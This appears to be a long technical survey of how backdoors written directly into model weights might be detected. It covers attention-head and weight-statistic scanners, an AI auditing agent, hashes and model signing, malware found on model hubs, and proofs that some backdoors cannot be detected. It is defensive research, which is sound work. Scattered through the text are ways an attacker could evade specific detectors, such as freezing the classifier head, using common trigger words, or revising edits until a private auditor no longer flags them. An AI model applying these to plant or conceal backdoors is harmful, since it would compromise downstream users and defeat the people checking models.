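Shuffling could in principle catch an implant like DF-LoGiT. If the trigger patterns still worked after being moved, the label would stay "goldfish" while the labels of clean pictures changed, which would be suspicious. But if the patterns worked only in their original places, or the defence cut them up, shuffling would break the trigger and the filter would detect nothing unusual. A fairly simple experiment could show which happens.

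Heavier deletion is also worth trying. Wang, Wang and Jing found a threshold of 57 label changes in 100 trials at 40% deletion. If the threshold for DeiT-Small were similar, the filter would catch most pictures with two DF-LoGiT patterns, because their labels would change in about 65% of trials. Pictures with three patterns would still pass, because their labels would change in only 36% of trials.

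### Comparing attention heads

DetectViT, the detector that Huang and colleagues proposed in November 2026, doesn't alter the picture at all. It examines how the attention heads distribute the [CLS] token's attention over the patches. On a clean picture, different heads usually look at different regions and concentrate to a similar degree. A trigger can disturb this in two ways, and DetectViT has a score for each:

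- **Overlap.** A conspicuous patch may draw almost all heads to the same place. The score is the average similarity between pairs of heads.
- **Uneven concentration.** A faint trigger may capture some heads more than others. The score is the variance of the heads' entropies, where entropy is low if a head concentrates on a few patches and high if it spreads its attention widely.

DetectViT takes each score from the layer where it is highest. It rejects a picture if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for 64 to 128 clean pictures, which can come from any collection. In the main tests, on four trained attacks, it caught 91% to 100% of triggered pictures and wrongly rejected 0.2% to 5.9% of clean ones.

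The second score looks relevant to DF-LoGiT, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. DF-LoGiT uses separate heads in the first layer to detect its patterns, so a triggered picture could make those heads concentrate their attention while the rest behave normally. If two of DeiT-Small's six first-layer heads put all their attention on one patch each (entropy 0) and the other four spread theirs evenly over 196 patches (entropy ln 196, or 5.28), the variance is about 6.2. In the test on a model that describes pictures in words, the score's peak averaged 1.0 for clean pictures and 2.3 for triggered ones.

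Real heads would show a smaller contrast than this extreme case. A more serious problem is that the defender calibrates the threshold on the suspect model. If the edited heads also concentrate on some patch of an ordinary picture, the threshold will rise and the defence may miss the trigger.

Huang and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid both signals without ruining the attack. When they penalised both signals during training, one attack's success rate fell to 15% and another's to 11%, while a third kept working but halved the model's accuracy. All of these backdoors were introduced through training. An attacker who edits the weights directly can choose which heads to change and how strongly they respond, and so might avoid both signals without these losses.

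## Can the weights themselves show signs of tampering?

A defender who has only the weights cannot use defences that check live inputs, but can still inspect the weights themselves. Static weight inspection does this without running the model, and some related methods run only its last layers on artificial inputs. Most of these methods focus on the classifier head, because a backdoor succeeds only if the target class gets the highest score there. Whether they can detect an implant therefore depends largely on whether the attacker changed the head.

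### How poisoned training changes the head

The head gives class i the score zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ, where f is the model's final representation of the picture. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a triggered picture labelled with the target class t is

L = −ln pₜ

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score zₜ is pₜ − 1. Since zₜ changes with wₜ at the rate f, the chain rule gives

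∂L/∂wₜ = (pₜ − 1) f and ∂L/∂bₜ = pₜ − 1

In gradient descent with step size η, each triggered picture adds η(1 − pₜ)f to the target class's weights, where pₜ is the probability the model gives that class. If pₜ is 0.05 early in training, the picture adds 0.95ηf, but once pₜ reaches 0.99, it adds only 0.01ηf. The same picture subtracts ηpⱼf from the weights of every other class j.

Clean pictures have the same effect on the weights of their own classes, so the classes of a clean model stay roughly in balance. Poisoning upsets this balance. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, and Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set. If all 5,000 poisoned pictures came from other classes, the target class would have 10,000 examples and each of the others about 4,400.

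The simplest test based on this reasoning, called DQ, looks for a class whose average weight is unusually high. It suits networks whose final representation f contains no negative numbers, because every triggered picture then raises the target class's weights or leaves them unchanged. In a vision transformer, f usually has negative entries too, so triggered pictures can make wₜ longer without raising its average. This may be why DQ failed on the transformers that Yu and colleagues tested. They also found a poisoned ResNet-18 in which the target class's bias stood out but its average weight did not.

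### Detectors that need no pictures

Instead of choosing a statistic by hand, a defender can train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. MNTD (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains one on a collection of both kinds and then applies it to the suspect model. The classifier can only learn from the backdoors in its collection, so it may miss a backdoor edited directly into the weights.

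Two other methods examine the later layers. For each class, FreeEagle (2023) feeds artificial internal values into the second half of the network and adjusts them to maximise that class's score. It flags any class whose maximum is an outlier. BARBIE (2025) instead uses a score meant to capture how differently clean and backdoored models separate their internal representations. Both methods are slow because they repeat an optimisation for every class.

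DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2026, is purely static and examines only the head. For each class, it calculates 12 basic measures, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias and the angle to the other classes' weights. It also compares each measure across classes in four ways and adds two combined measures, for a total of 62 indicators. DFBScanner averages a selection of these into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

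The table shows how these methods performed on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. MNTD was not part of the comparison.

| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| FreeEagle | 37.9% | 12.4% | 10 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.0% | 1.7 hours |
| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1 millisecond |

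DFBScanner's 0.95% false alarm rate comes from two false alarms among the 210 clean models in the smaller set, although the paper's abstract gives it alongside a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models. On the larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16 clean ones (4.19%).

HTell, by much the same team, tests the head's behaviour without reading its weights. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, argue that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of internal representations that the head assigns to the target class. Random representations should then fall into that region unusually often. HTell feeds N random vectors into the head and averages the probability each class receives:

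rᵢ = (1/N) Σ pₙ,ᵢ

It flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. For some networks it uses the square root of the summed squares instead, which gives more weight to a few very strong responses. The threshold was 0.179 in one test on classifiers with ten classes, where an even split would give each class 0.1. With 43 classes, the threshold was 0.081, and an even split would give each class 0.023.

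HTell flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. In a further test, it caught all 48 backdoored networks when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned and 43 of 48 when 1% were, which supports the idea that the amount of poison matters. Editing a model's weights directly involves no poisoned pictures, so any trace in the model's head must have another cause.

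Both scanners can check a model without images, but calibrating them requires other models. DFBScanner's main configuration used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and HTell's used 85 clean and 485 backdoored. Someone who downloads a single model of an unusual design can't easily assemble such a set.

A platform that hosts many models of the same design can also look for outliers among them, without any calibration models. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing one to three backdoored models into each group of clean ones. Over three runs they found 104 of 108 backdoored models, with at most one false alarm per run among 382 clean ones. The approach assumes that most models in the group are clean.

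### Results on edited models

Both scanners work well on some implants. Each flagged all 64 models with a DFBA backdoor and none of the 64 clean models in the same test. HTell ran with its settings from the main benchmark, without first being tuned to DFBA.

The gradient argument can't explain this result, because DFBA involves no training. The scanners probably succeed because DFBA's chain of neurons ends in the head. To make one neuron decide the label, the attacker has to give it a strong connection to the target class, which changes that class's weights. DQ caught all 32 ResNet-18 models with DFBA but only one of the 32 VGG16 models, so the average weight alone isn't a reliable sign of this change.

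The scanners also did well at detecting bit-flip attacks, which can happen while the model is running. These attacks usually alter the last layer because they need the fewest flips there. In this test, the length of the weight vector could reliably separate clean and backdoored models, but the average weight could not.

| Test | DFBScanner | HTell | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBA, convolutional networks | 64 of 64 caught, 0 of 64 false alarms | 64 of 64 caught, 0 of 64 false alarms | 64 of 64 caught, 29 of 64 false alarms |
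| Bit flips, convolutional networks | 40 of 40 caught, 0 of 20 false alarms | 39 of 40 caught, 0 of 20 false alarms | 40 of 40 caught, 3 of 20 false alarms |
| Poisoned vision transformers, 200 classes | 96.8% caught | No separate figure | No separate figure |

HTell's detection rate for vision transformers must also be high. It detected 99.38% of the 1,120 backdoored models in the 200-class test, so it missed about seven. If the test divided the models evenly among its four network designs, HTell detected at least 97% of the transformers. But all these transformers had learned their backdoors in training. Neither paper includes a transformer with a backdoor written directly into its weights, or any of Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors.

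### What if the head never changes?

A backdoor can succeed without any change to the head. Suppose the trigger changes the final representation from f to f + δ. Yu and colleagues write the condition for the target class to beat class j by a margin Δ as

(wₜ − wⱼ) · f + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

The first term is the ordinary classification of the picture, and the other two have to outweigh it. The part of the second term that involves the target class is

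wₜ · δ = |wₜ| |δ| cos φ

where φ is the angle between wₜ and δ. If the two are nearly at right angles at first, training can raise the product by lengthening wₜ or turning it towards δ. DF-LoGiT leaves wₜ alone and makes δ point along it. The cosine is then 1 from the start, and the attacker can raise the target class's score by making δ longer.

DFBScanner examines only the head, which DF-LoGiT leaves unchanged, so it must return the same result for a DF-LoGiT checkpoint as for the original. HTell has the same problem when it probes only the head. Across many models, these head-only scans would flag checkpoints with such implants about as often as they flag clean ones.

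Experiments on trained backdoors come close to this. In both scanner papers, the researchers trained a clean model, froze its head and then trained a backdoor into the remaining layers. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, with false alarm rates of 6.06% and 0%. HTell caught 10.7% and 5.0%. In the HTell experiment, freezing the head to evade detection lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and slightly raised the attack success rate.

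HTell's detection rate recovered to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on traffic signs when Yu and colleagues fed the random vectors in one block earlier, although they report no false alarm rates for this version. The result suggests that a trained backdoor leaves traces in the last block even if the head is frozen.

The same change may not help with DF-LoGiT. Its last layer adds the shift towards the target class only if the flag's value exceeds a threshold. HTell chooses the spread of its random vectors from the model's responses to noise pictures, which are very unlikely to set the flag. If the threshold were one standard deviation above the average of the random values, about 16% of vectors would exceed it and "goldfish" would stand out. At three standard deviations, about 0.13% would. With 1,000 classes, an even split gives each class 0.1% of the vectors, so ordinary differences between classes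 could easily hide an excess of that size.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

A trigger's effect on the layers before the head can be surprisingly simple. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, took pairs of pictures, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference between their internal states in a given layer l:

r = average of (xₜ − x)

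Here x is the internal state for the clean picture and xₜ the state for the same picture with the trigger. The result is a single direction for each layer. Adding it to the internal states of clean pictures, across all tokens, sent 93.7% of them to the target class. The researchers then removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the tokens with

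W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The layers could then no longer write along the direction r̂. Across 33 poisoned models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a backdoor whose trigger blends a faint picture into the whole image.

A defender can't repeat this without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore also propose a detector that uses only the weights. They suspected that some backdoors create a shortcut in which an early layer already writes in the direction of the target class. For each class i, the detector takes the head's weights cᵢ, measures how strongly the output weights of the first few layers align with them, and combines the alignments above a threshold t into a score sᵢ. It then calculates

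Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

and flags the model if Z is above 3. If the two highest scores were 12 and 4 and the standard deviation 2, Z would be 4.

The detector works on only some triggers. It easily found backdoors whose trigger warps the picture slightly (WaNet) or reduces its colour precision (BPP). A trigger with a different faint pattern for each picture (SSBA) was often borderline, and the detector did not work on patch triggers such as the one by Liu and colleagues. This fits the researchers' finding that information about a faint trigger spread over the picture reached the [CLS] token earlier than information about a patch.

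Karayalçin and colleagues plot Z for many combinations of layers and thresholds, but give no overall detection rate. A defender would have to choose one combination without knowing the trigger. They tested only poisoned models, so there is no result for an edited transformer. DF-LoGiT probably doesn't produce the early alignment that this detector needs, because the neuron that writes towards the target class is in the last layer.

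### DF-LoGiT's weight statistics

Shen and colleagues argue that DF-LoGiT also evades weight inspection. Their evidence concerns the edits that protect the flag as it passes through the middle layers. They compared the weights before and after these edits on two common checks. One uses singular values, which show how strongly a matrix can stretch its inputs in different directions, and the other uses the lengths of the matrix's rows and columns. Both measures were almost identical before and after the edits.

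The plots show one of these middle layers, and Shen and colleagues write that the others look similar. That seems plausible, since they made the same kind of edit in each. But the plots don't cover the edits in the first and last layers, so the evidence supports only the claim that the protective edits don't stand out on these two checks.

Even those edits leave a trace, though neither check is likely to reveal it. In each affected matrix, the weights that would write to the flag's position are a copy of another row or column. The copied numbers are small but ordinary, so they barely affect a histogram of lengths. A defender could instead search for exact duplicates. The attention layer's 384×384 output matrix has 73,536 pairs to compare, which takes a computer very little time. Two rows of 384 trained numbers would almost never match exactly by chance, unless both consisted of zeros. DeiT-S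 has ten middle layers with two edited matrices each, so the search should find about 20 matches. An attacker who knew about the check could avoid exact copies.

The neuron that reads the flag in the last layer should also look unusual. It responds to just one of the [CLS] token's 384 numbers, so its other 383 input weights must be zero or negligible. If an ordinary neuron's weights were random and followed a bell curve, the square of the largest would make up only about 2% or 3% of the sum of the squares. For this neuron, that share would be close to 100%.

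### Does a neuron point at one class?

The most direct evidence may be in the same neuron's output weights, a column of 384 numbers that the neuron adds to the [CLS] token when it is active. In DF-LoGiT, this column points in exactly the same direction as the target class's weights in the head. A defender could calculate the cosine between each neuron's column and each class's head weights, and look for values close to 1. Shen and colleagues do not report this test, so the following calculation only illustrates how it might work.

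Take two random directions in 384 dimensions. By symmetry, one of them can serve as the first axis, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, scaled to length 1. The squares of its 384 coordinates add up to 1 and are all equal on average, so each has an average of 1/384. The cosine averages zero, which makes its standard deviation

√(1/384) ≈ 0.051

A column that points exactly along a class direction has a cosine of 1, which is about 20 standard deviations above the average.

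Chance alone wouldn't produce such a value, even across the many comparisons the defender would be making. The last layer of DeiT-S has 1,536 MLP neurons and the head has 1,000 classes, which gives about 1.5 million cosines. If all the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.25.

Trained columns are not random, however. The last layer of a clean model partly serves to raise the scores of the correct classes, so some of its neurons may point closely at one class. A defender would have to measure the highest cosines in several clean models before setting a threshold. Until somebody does this, the calculation suggests a test but doesn't prove that the test would detect DF-LoGiT.

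An attacker could also turn the column partly away from the target class. With a cosine of 0.25, the column would have to be four times as long to raise the target's score by the same amount, unless the neuron became more active, and that length could look suspicious. The attacker could avoid this by spreading the shift over several neurons, but would then have to change more weights.

### An AI agent as auditor

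An AI agent has used a similar clue to find edited models. In November 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to the weights of the vision-language models that other agents had backdoored. The auditing agent could not run the models and had no clean copies, sample inputs or pictures containing triggers. It had to classify each model as edited, unedited or undetermined. It flagged every backdoored model and classified every clean one as unedited.

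The agent's log records three signs of editing:

- A few layers had rows or columns of unusual length, or changes confined to a few directions, while the layers around them looked smooth.
- Altered weights in the image-processing part carried a signal through channels that were otherwise dormant.
- Some weights in the language part pointed towards the output word the attacker wanted, such as "Safe", and suppressed competing words such as "Unsafe".

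The third sign corresponds to a neuron pointing at one class in an image classifier. Unlike a fixed threshold, the agent could also check whether large weights were a normal feature of the design or a dedicated path to a single output word. It did this when it found large weights in a clean model, rather than assuming they were suspicious.

The edited models may have been less alike than the log suggests. Dabholkar and colleagues write that the detecting agent consistently found these three patterns. But they also report that one of the editing agents backdoored ShieldGemma 2 by changing only the part that processes images. Its edits made a triggered picture look like a blank grey one to the unedited language part. The third pattern can't have been present in that model, so the detecting agent must have relied on other evidence.

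The sample was also small, as the paper describes only seven successfully edited models, based on five originals. An auditor that catches only 65% of such models would still catch all seven about 5% of the time. Dabholkar and colleagues don't state how many clean models they used. If they used the five originals, an auditor with a 45% false alarm rate would still clear all five about 5% of the time. The paper also doesn't name the model that performed the audit, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

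The auditing agent also examined edits made by agents that had to preserve normal behaviour and make the trigger work, but were not told to keep the weights inconspicuous. Some edits were so extreme that quantisation ruined the model. An attacker could run a similar auditor privately and revise the edits until it no longer flagged them. The original edits took few resources, so an attacker could make several more attempts.

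## Does comparing the file with a trusted copy settle the matter?

Writing an implant into a model changes the file, even if the edited weights look ordinary. A defender can therefore detect the edit by comparing the file with a reference copy, without knowing what a backdoor looks like. This works even against the Sparse Backdoor, because the noise that hides it also changes the file. However, the defender can't tell from the comparison whether the reference copy is clean.

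### Hashes

The quickest way to compare the two files is by their cryptographic hashes, which doesn't require the whole reference copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the publisher announced, the file is almost certainly identical to the publisher's.

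*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which describes pre-trained models altered to leak their users' training data, recommends that publishers release such hashes and that users insist on them. This would make it harder to pass off a modified copy of a public model as the original, but only if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who controls the download page can post the edited file's hash there too.

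### How model signing works

A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hashes to a publisher's identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how to use it:

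1. The publisher computes a hash for every file in the release, including the configuration as well as the weights.
2. They put the hashes into a single list, called the manifest.
3. They sign the manifest with a private key that only they hold. Alternatively, they use Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to an online identity through a short-lived certificate.
4. They publish the signature as a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
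5. The downloader decides whose signature to accept and checks that the signature on the manifest is really from that publisher.
6. The downloader recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The check succeeds only if they all match.

CoSAI recommends checking the file right after the download and again just before loading the model. Publishers should also sign the model as early as possible. If an insider edits it after training but before signing, the signature will be valid for the edited version.

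The fifth step is easy to get wrong because anyone can sign their own files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed data-stealing malware. If the uploader had signed it, the signature would have been valid even though it was not OpenAI's.

NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models include checking that the signature belongs to an IBM address. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle platform that signs models automatically during upload. Signing at upload protects a model from later changes, but not from an edit the uploader has already made.

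### A republished DeiT-Small

Suppose someone downloads DeiT-Small from an unfamiliar account, and the file contains the two-of-three implant that Shen and colleagues tested. They made the implanted model from a checkpoint in a public model library, so the original is easy to get. The downloaded file's hash won't match the original's, however well the implant evades other defences. The defender can then use the original without further tests.

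A hash can also differ for harmless reasons, since saving the same weights in another file format changes it. To find out what changed, the defender can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones, matrix by matrix:

D = W(suspect) − W(original)

If only the format changed, every number in D is zero. With the implant, the only nonzero numbers are in two matrices in each of the ten middle layers, in the weights that write to one particular entry of the [CLS] token's vector. These are 384 weights in the attention matrix and 1,536 in the MLP matrix, or 19,200 across the ten layers, less than 0.1% of the model. Ordinary training would not change only the weights that write to the same entry in each of these layers.

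The other differences are in the first and last layers. One is the output column of the neuron that raises the target class's score, which points exactly along the classifier head's weights for "goldfish". Subtracting the trusted copy would therefore reveal the target class as well as the edit. The defender could also recompute the trigger patterns, because the attack derives them from the checkpoint's own weights and the changes in the first layer show which weights it used. Shen and colleagues don't report trying either, but both results follow from the implant's design. They recommend stronger controls on where checkpoints come from and whether anyone has altered them.

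### When there is no clean, exact copy

If the original publisher is the attacker, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the subtraction gives zeros. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Sharif writes in a proposal for an internet standard that Sigstore signatures on model files don't cover the origin of the training data. A signature does show who published a backdoored model, so users can stop trusting that publisher.

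Sometimes the original is unavailable, or the downloader doesn't know which model it was. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) examines whether a model's weights and behaviour still reveal its ancestry after another publisher has trained it further. Such methods could help identify a base model for comparison. Without a base model, the defender has to look for signs of tampering in the suspect file alone, and scanners that do this may flag clean models too. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models but rated all 17 clean ones as suspicious.

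Legitimate changes, such as fine-tuning, merging several models or quantising one, can alter almost every weight, so the hash never matches and D is no longer mostly zeros. CoSAI wants whoever makes such a change to sign the result and link it to the earlier signatures. This establishes who changed the model, but not whether the change was harmless.

Quantisation is the easiest of these changes to check. If the publisher names the software and settings, the defender can quantise the trusted original in the same way and compare the results. Even without the exact settings, rounding limits how far a weight can move. With steps of 0.004, rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most 0.002, so an edit of 0.05 would be 25 times that limit. The defender can also repeat a merge if its maker names the parent models and the proportions. The defender can rarely repeat someone else's fine-tuning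 exactly, even with the same data.

### Searching the difference for a backdoor

After fine-tuning, the defender has to separate a possible backdoor from the changes that the training was meant to make. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple parts:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the output changes in response, and σ is the strength of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan expected the strongest parts to correspond to behaviour the model learned during fine-tuning.

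WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer of a language model. While the model runs, it measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with each direction and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags any input that produces a value outside these ranges.

The false alarm rate falls as the model processes more normal inputs. The nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so it would need 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The bound is a worst case, and the measured rates were between 0.07% and 0.70%.

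Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.67%, although their summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine. They think the rate was low because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. A rerun with other trigger words gave a much better result. An attacker could exploit this by choosing common words as the trigger.

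WeightWatch can't clear a checkpoint before use, because it detects a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives. It is also unreliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

All these backdoors came from training. If an attacker changes only one row of a matrix, D has just one non-zero part, which is easy to find. The attacker could hide the edit by also fine-tuning the model. A changed row of length 0.5 has a strength of about 0.5, so it could drop out of the top 20 if fine-tuning produced 20 stronger changes. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't test this combination.

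### Adapters

Some downloads contain only the difference from the original model. A LoRA adapter, for example, is a small add-on to a language model that stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The defender can examine this product without subtracting a trusted copy.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell them apart from their weights. It was 99% accurate on adapters trained for classification tasks and 100% accurate on those trained to generate text, and it also recognised some attacks not in its training set. They then tried to remove the backdoors. The best method, Fine-mixing, combines the suspect weights with clean pre-trained ones and then fine-tunes the result. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, with a clean accuracy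 of 96.12%.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses only 20 numbers per adapter. These are five statistics for each of one layer's four attention matrices, such as how much of the change lies in the matrix's strongest direction. For each of three model families, a detector was calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without a mistake. However, a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors handle new attacks.

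The two latest studies found different signs of a backdoor in their adapters. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the overall size of the change was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of size separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. Which statistic works seems to depend on how the adapters were trained, so it is hard to predict how well either detector would work on an adapter edited by hand.

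### What scans of model hubs have found

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Two had a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The other three used the chat template, a short program in the file that formats each conversation, to make AI agents download and run a script.

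Neither method changes the weights, so subtracting a trusted copy's weights would have revealed nothing. A hash would have exposed the changes, because it covers the whole file. Earlier in the year, Hodgkinson had examined about 156,000 GGUF models in *Trust at Inference Time*, found roughly 50 distinct chat templates and judged none of them malicious.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) followed up two days after Düzgün's report. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from another distributor, Ollama, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified the file by its SHA-256 hash without downloading the model. Hashes can therefore track known malicious files as well as confirm trusted ones.

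Other investigations have mostly found malicious code too. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, with code that stole passwords or gave attackers remote control. The Next Web (2026) reports a much larger figure from the security company Protect AI, about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, but this count includes issues that were only suspicious. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed Llama model whose files contained a password stealer and no weights.

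The closest case to a backdoor in the weights comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which tested 49 language models from Hugging Face and flagged three. One was a toxic-comment classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month. It misclassified 96% of test samples written to have a particular perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. The researchers suspected a backdoor and told Hugging Face, which suggested discussing the model on its forum. Nobody has confirmed that the behaviour was planted, or that it was done by editing the weights.

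None of these reports confirms a weight-level implant on a public hub. But most of the scans checked for malicious code or templates and would not have detected edited weights, so they give little idea of how many implants exist.

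## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

Most detection methods look for a particular trace, and an attacker who knows which trace can try not to leave it. A later method may then find a different trace that the attacker overlooked. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical method can detect, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Undetectability as a game

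Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the question a precise form. They compare an honest training algorithm with an attacker's algorithm, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key for activating the backdoor. Their definition amounts to a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two algorithms and uses it to produce a model.
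2. The referee gives the model to a detector, which knows both algorithms but not the key or the result of the toss.
3. The detector answers "clean" or "backdoored".

The detector's score is its distinguishing advantage, as in the Sparse Backdoor tests. With a fair coin, this equals

advantage = |2 × P(right answer) − 1|

A detector that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This excludes a detector that tries every possible key, which would take longer than the age of the universe for a key of a few hundred bits.

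In the black-box version of the game, the detector can only run the model on inputs of its choice, while in the white-box version it can also read every weight. Someone who downloads a checkpoint has white-box access, so a proof that a backdoor is undetectable in the black-box version doesn't show that they can't detect it.

### Any model, or any detector

The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every classifier. Their backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Even someone who reads all the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger reconstruction must fail. But the weights contain the procedure that checks the signature, and Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it, so static weight inspection might still reveal the backdoor.

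They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only slightly larger, so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A defender would probably notice this, because ordinary training always changes a model at least slightly.

The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. One kind computes

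sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are generated randomly and never change. The attacker replaces gᵢ and bᵢ with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a detector able to distinguish these numbers from random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Modern encryption relies on these problems being hard, even for quantum computers. The guarantee holds even if the detector has the training data.

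The proof depends on knowing exactly how clean weights are distributed. Here they are drawn independently from a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a trained vision transformer's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether this backdoor could survive further training.

### The Sparse Backdoor theorem

Choudhary and colleagues created the missing distribution themselves. The clean model in their version of the game is the noised reference from their detector tests, a trained classifier with random noise added to some weights in its fully connected layers. The noised model gives the same label as the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of test pictures, depending on the network and dataset. The trigger's success rate changes by less than one percentage point, so the noise alone doesn't create a backdoor.

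The backdoored model has the same kind of noise and, in addition, a signal along a secret direction. If w is the list of weights that feed one neuron, the detector has to distinguish

w + noise from w + noise + signal

The proof even lets the detector know w. Subtracting it leaves a standard statistical problem called sparse PCA detection, after principal component analysis. The detector receives t lists of d random numbers, which come from one of two normal distributions:

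N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the first case, the lists vary equally in every direction. In the second, they have extra variance θ along a secret direction v that involves only k of the d coordinates. Anyone who knew v could tell the two cases apart by measuring the variance along it. Someone who didn't know v could search every set of k coordinates, but for d = 384 and k = 19 there are about 7 × 10³¹ such sets.

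The theorem turns a backdoor detector into a solver for this problem. Someone with an efficient detector could take any sparse PCA problem, scale its lists of numbers, add them to the weights of a trained classifier, and run the detector on the result. The result would be a clean model from the game if the lists were pure noise, and a backdoored one if they contained a secret direction. The detector's answer would therefore solve the sparse PCA problem with the same advantage. For a network with several altered layers, Choudhary and colleagues change one layer at a time and add up the advantages.

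Nobody has proved that sparse PCA is hard. The main evidence is its link to planted clique. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair among, say, 10,000 people know each other. Someone may then have picked a secret group and introduced all its members to one another, and the task is to detect whether this happened. No known efficient method reliably detects a group much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here.

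The resulting guarantee is weaker than those in cryptography. The theorem proves that the detector's advantage goes to zero as the layers get wider, but it doesn't establish how fast. For instance, an advantage of 1/ln(d), where d is the layer width, would be consistent with the theorem and would still be 0.17 at a width of 384.

### Applying the theorem to real checkpoints

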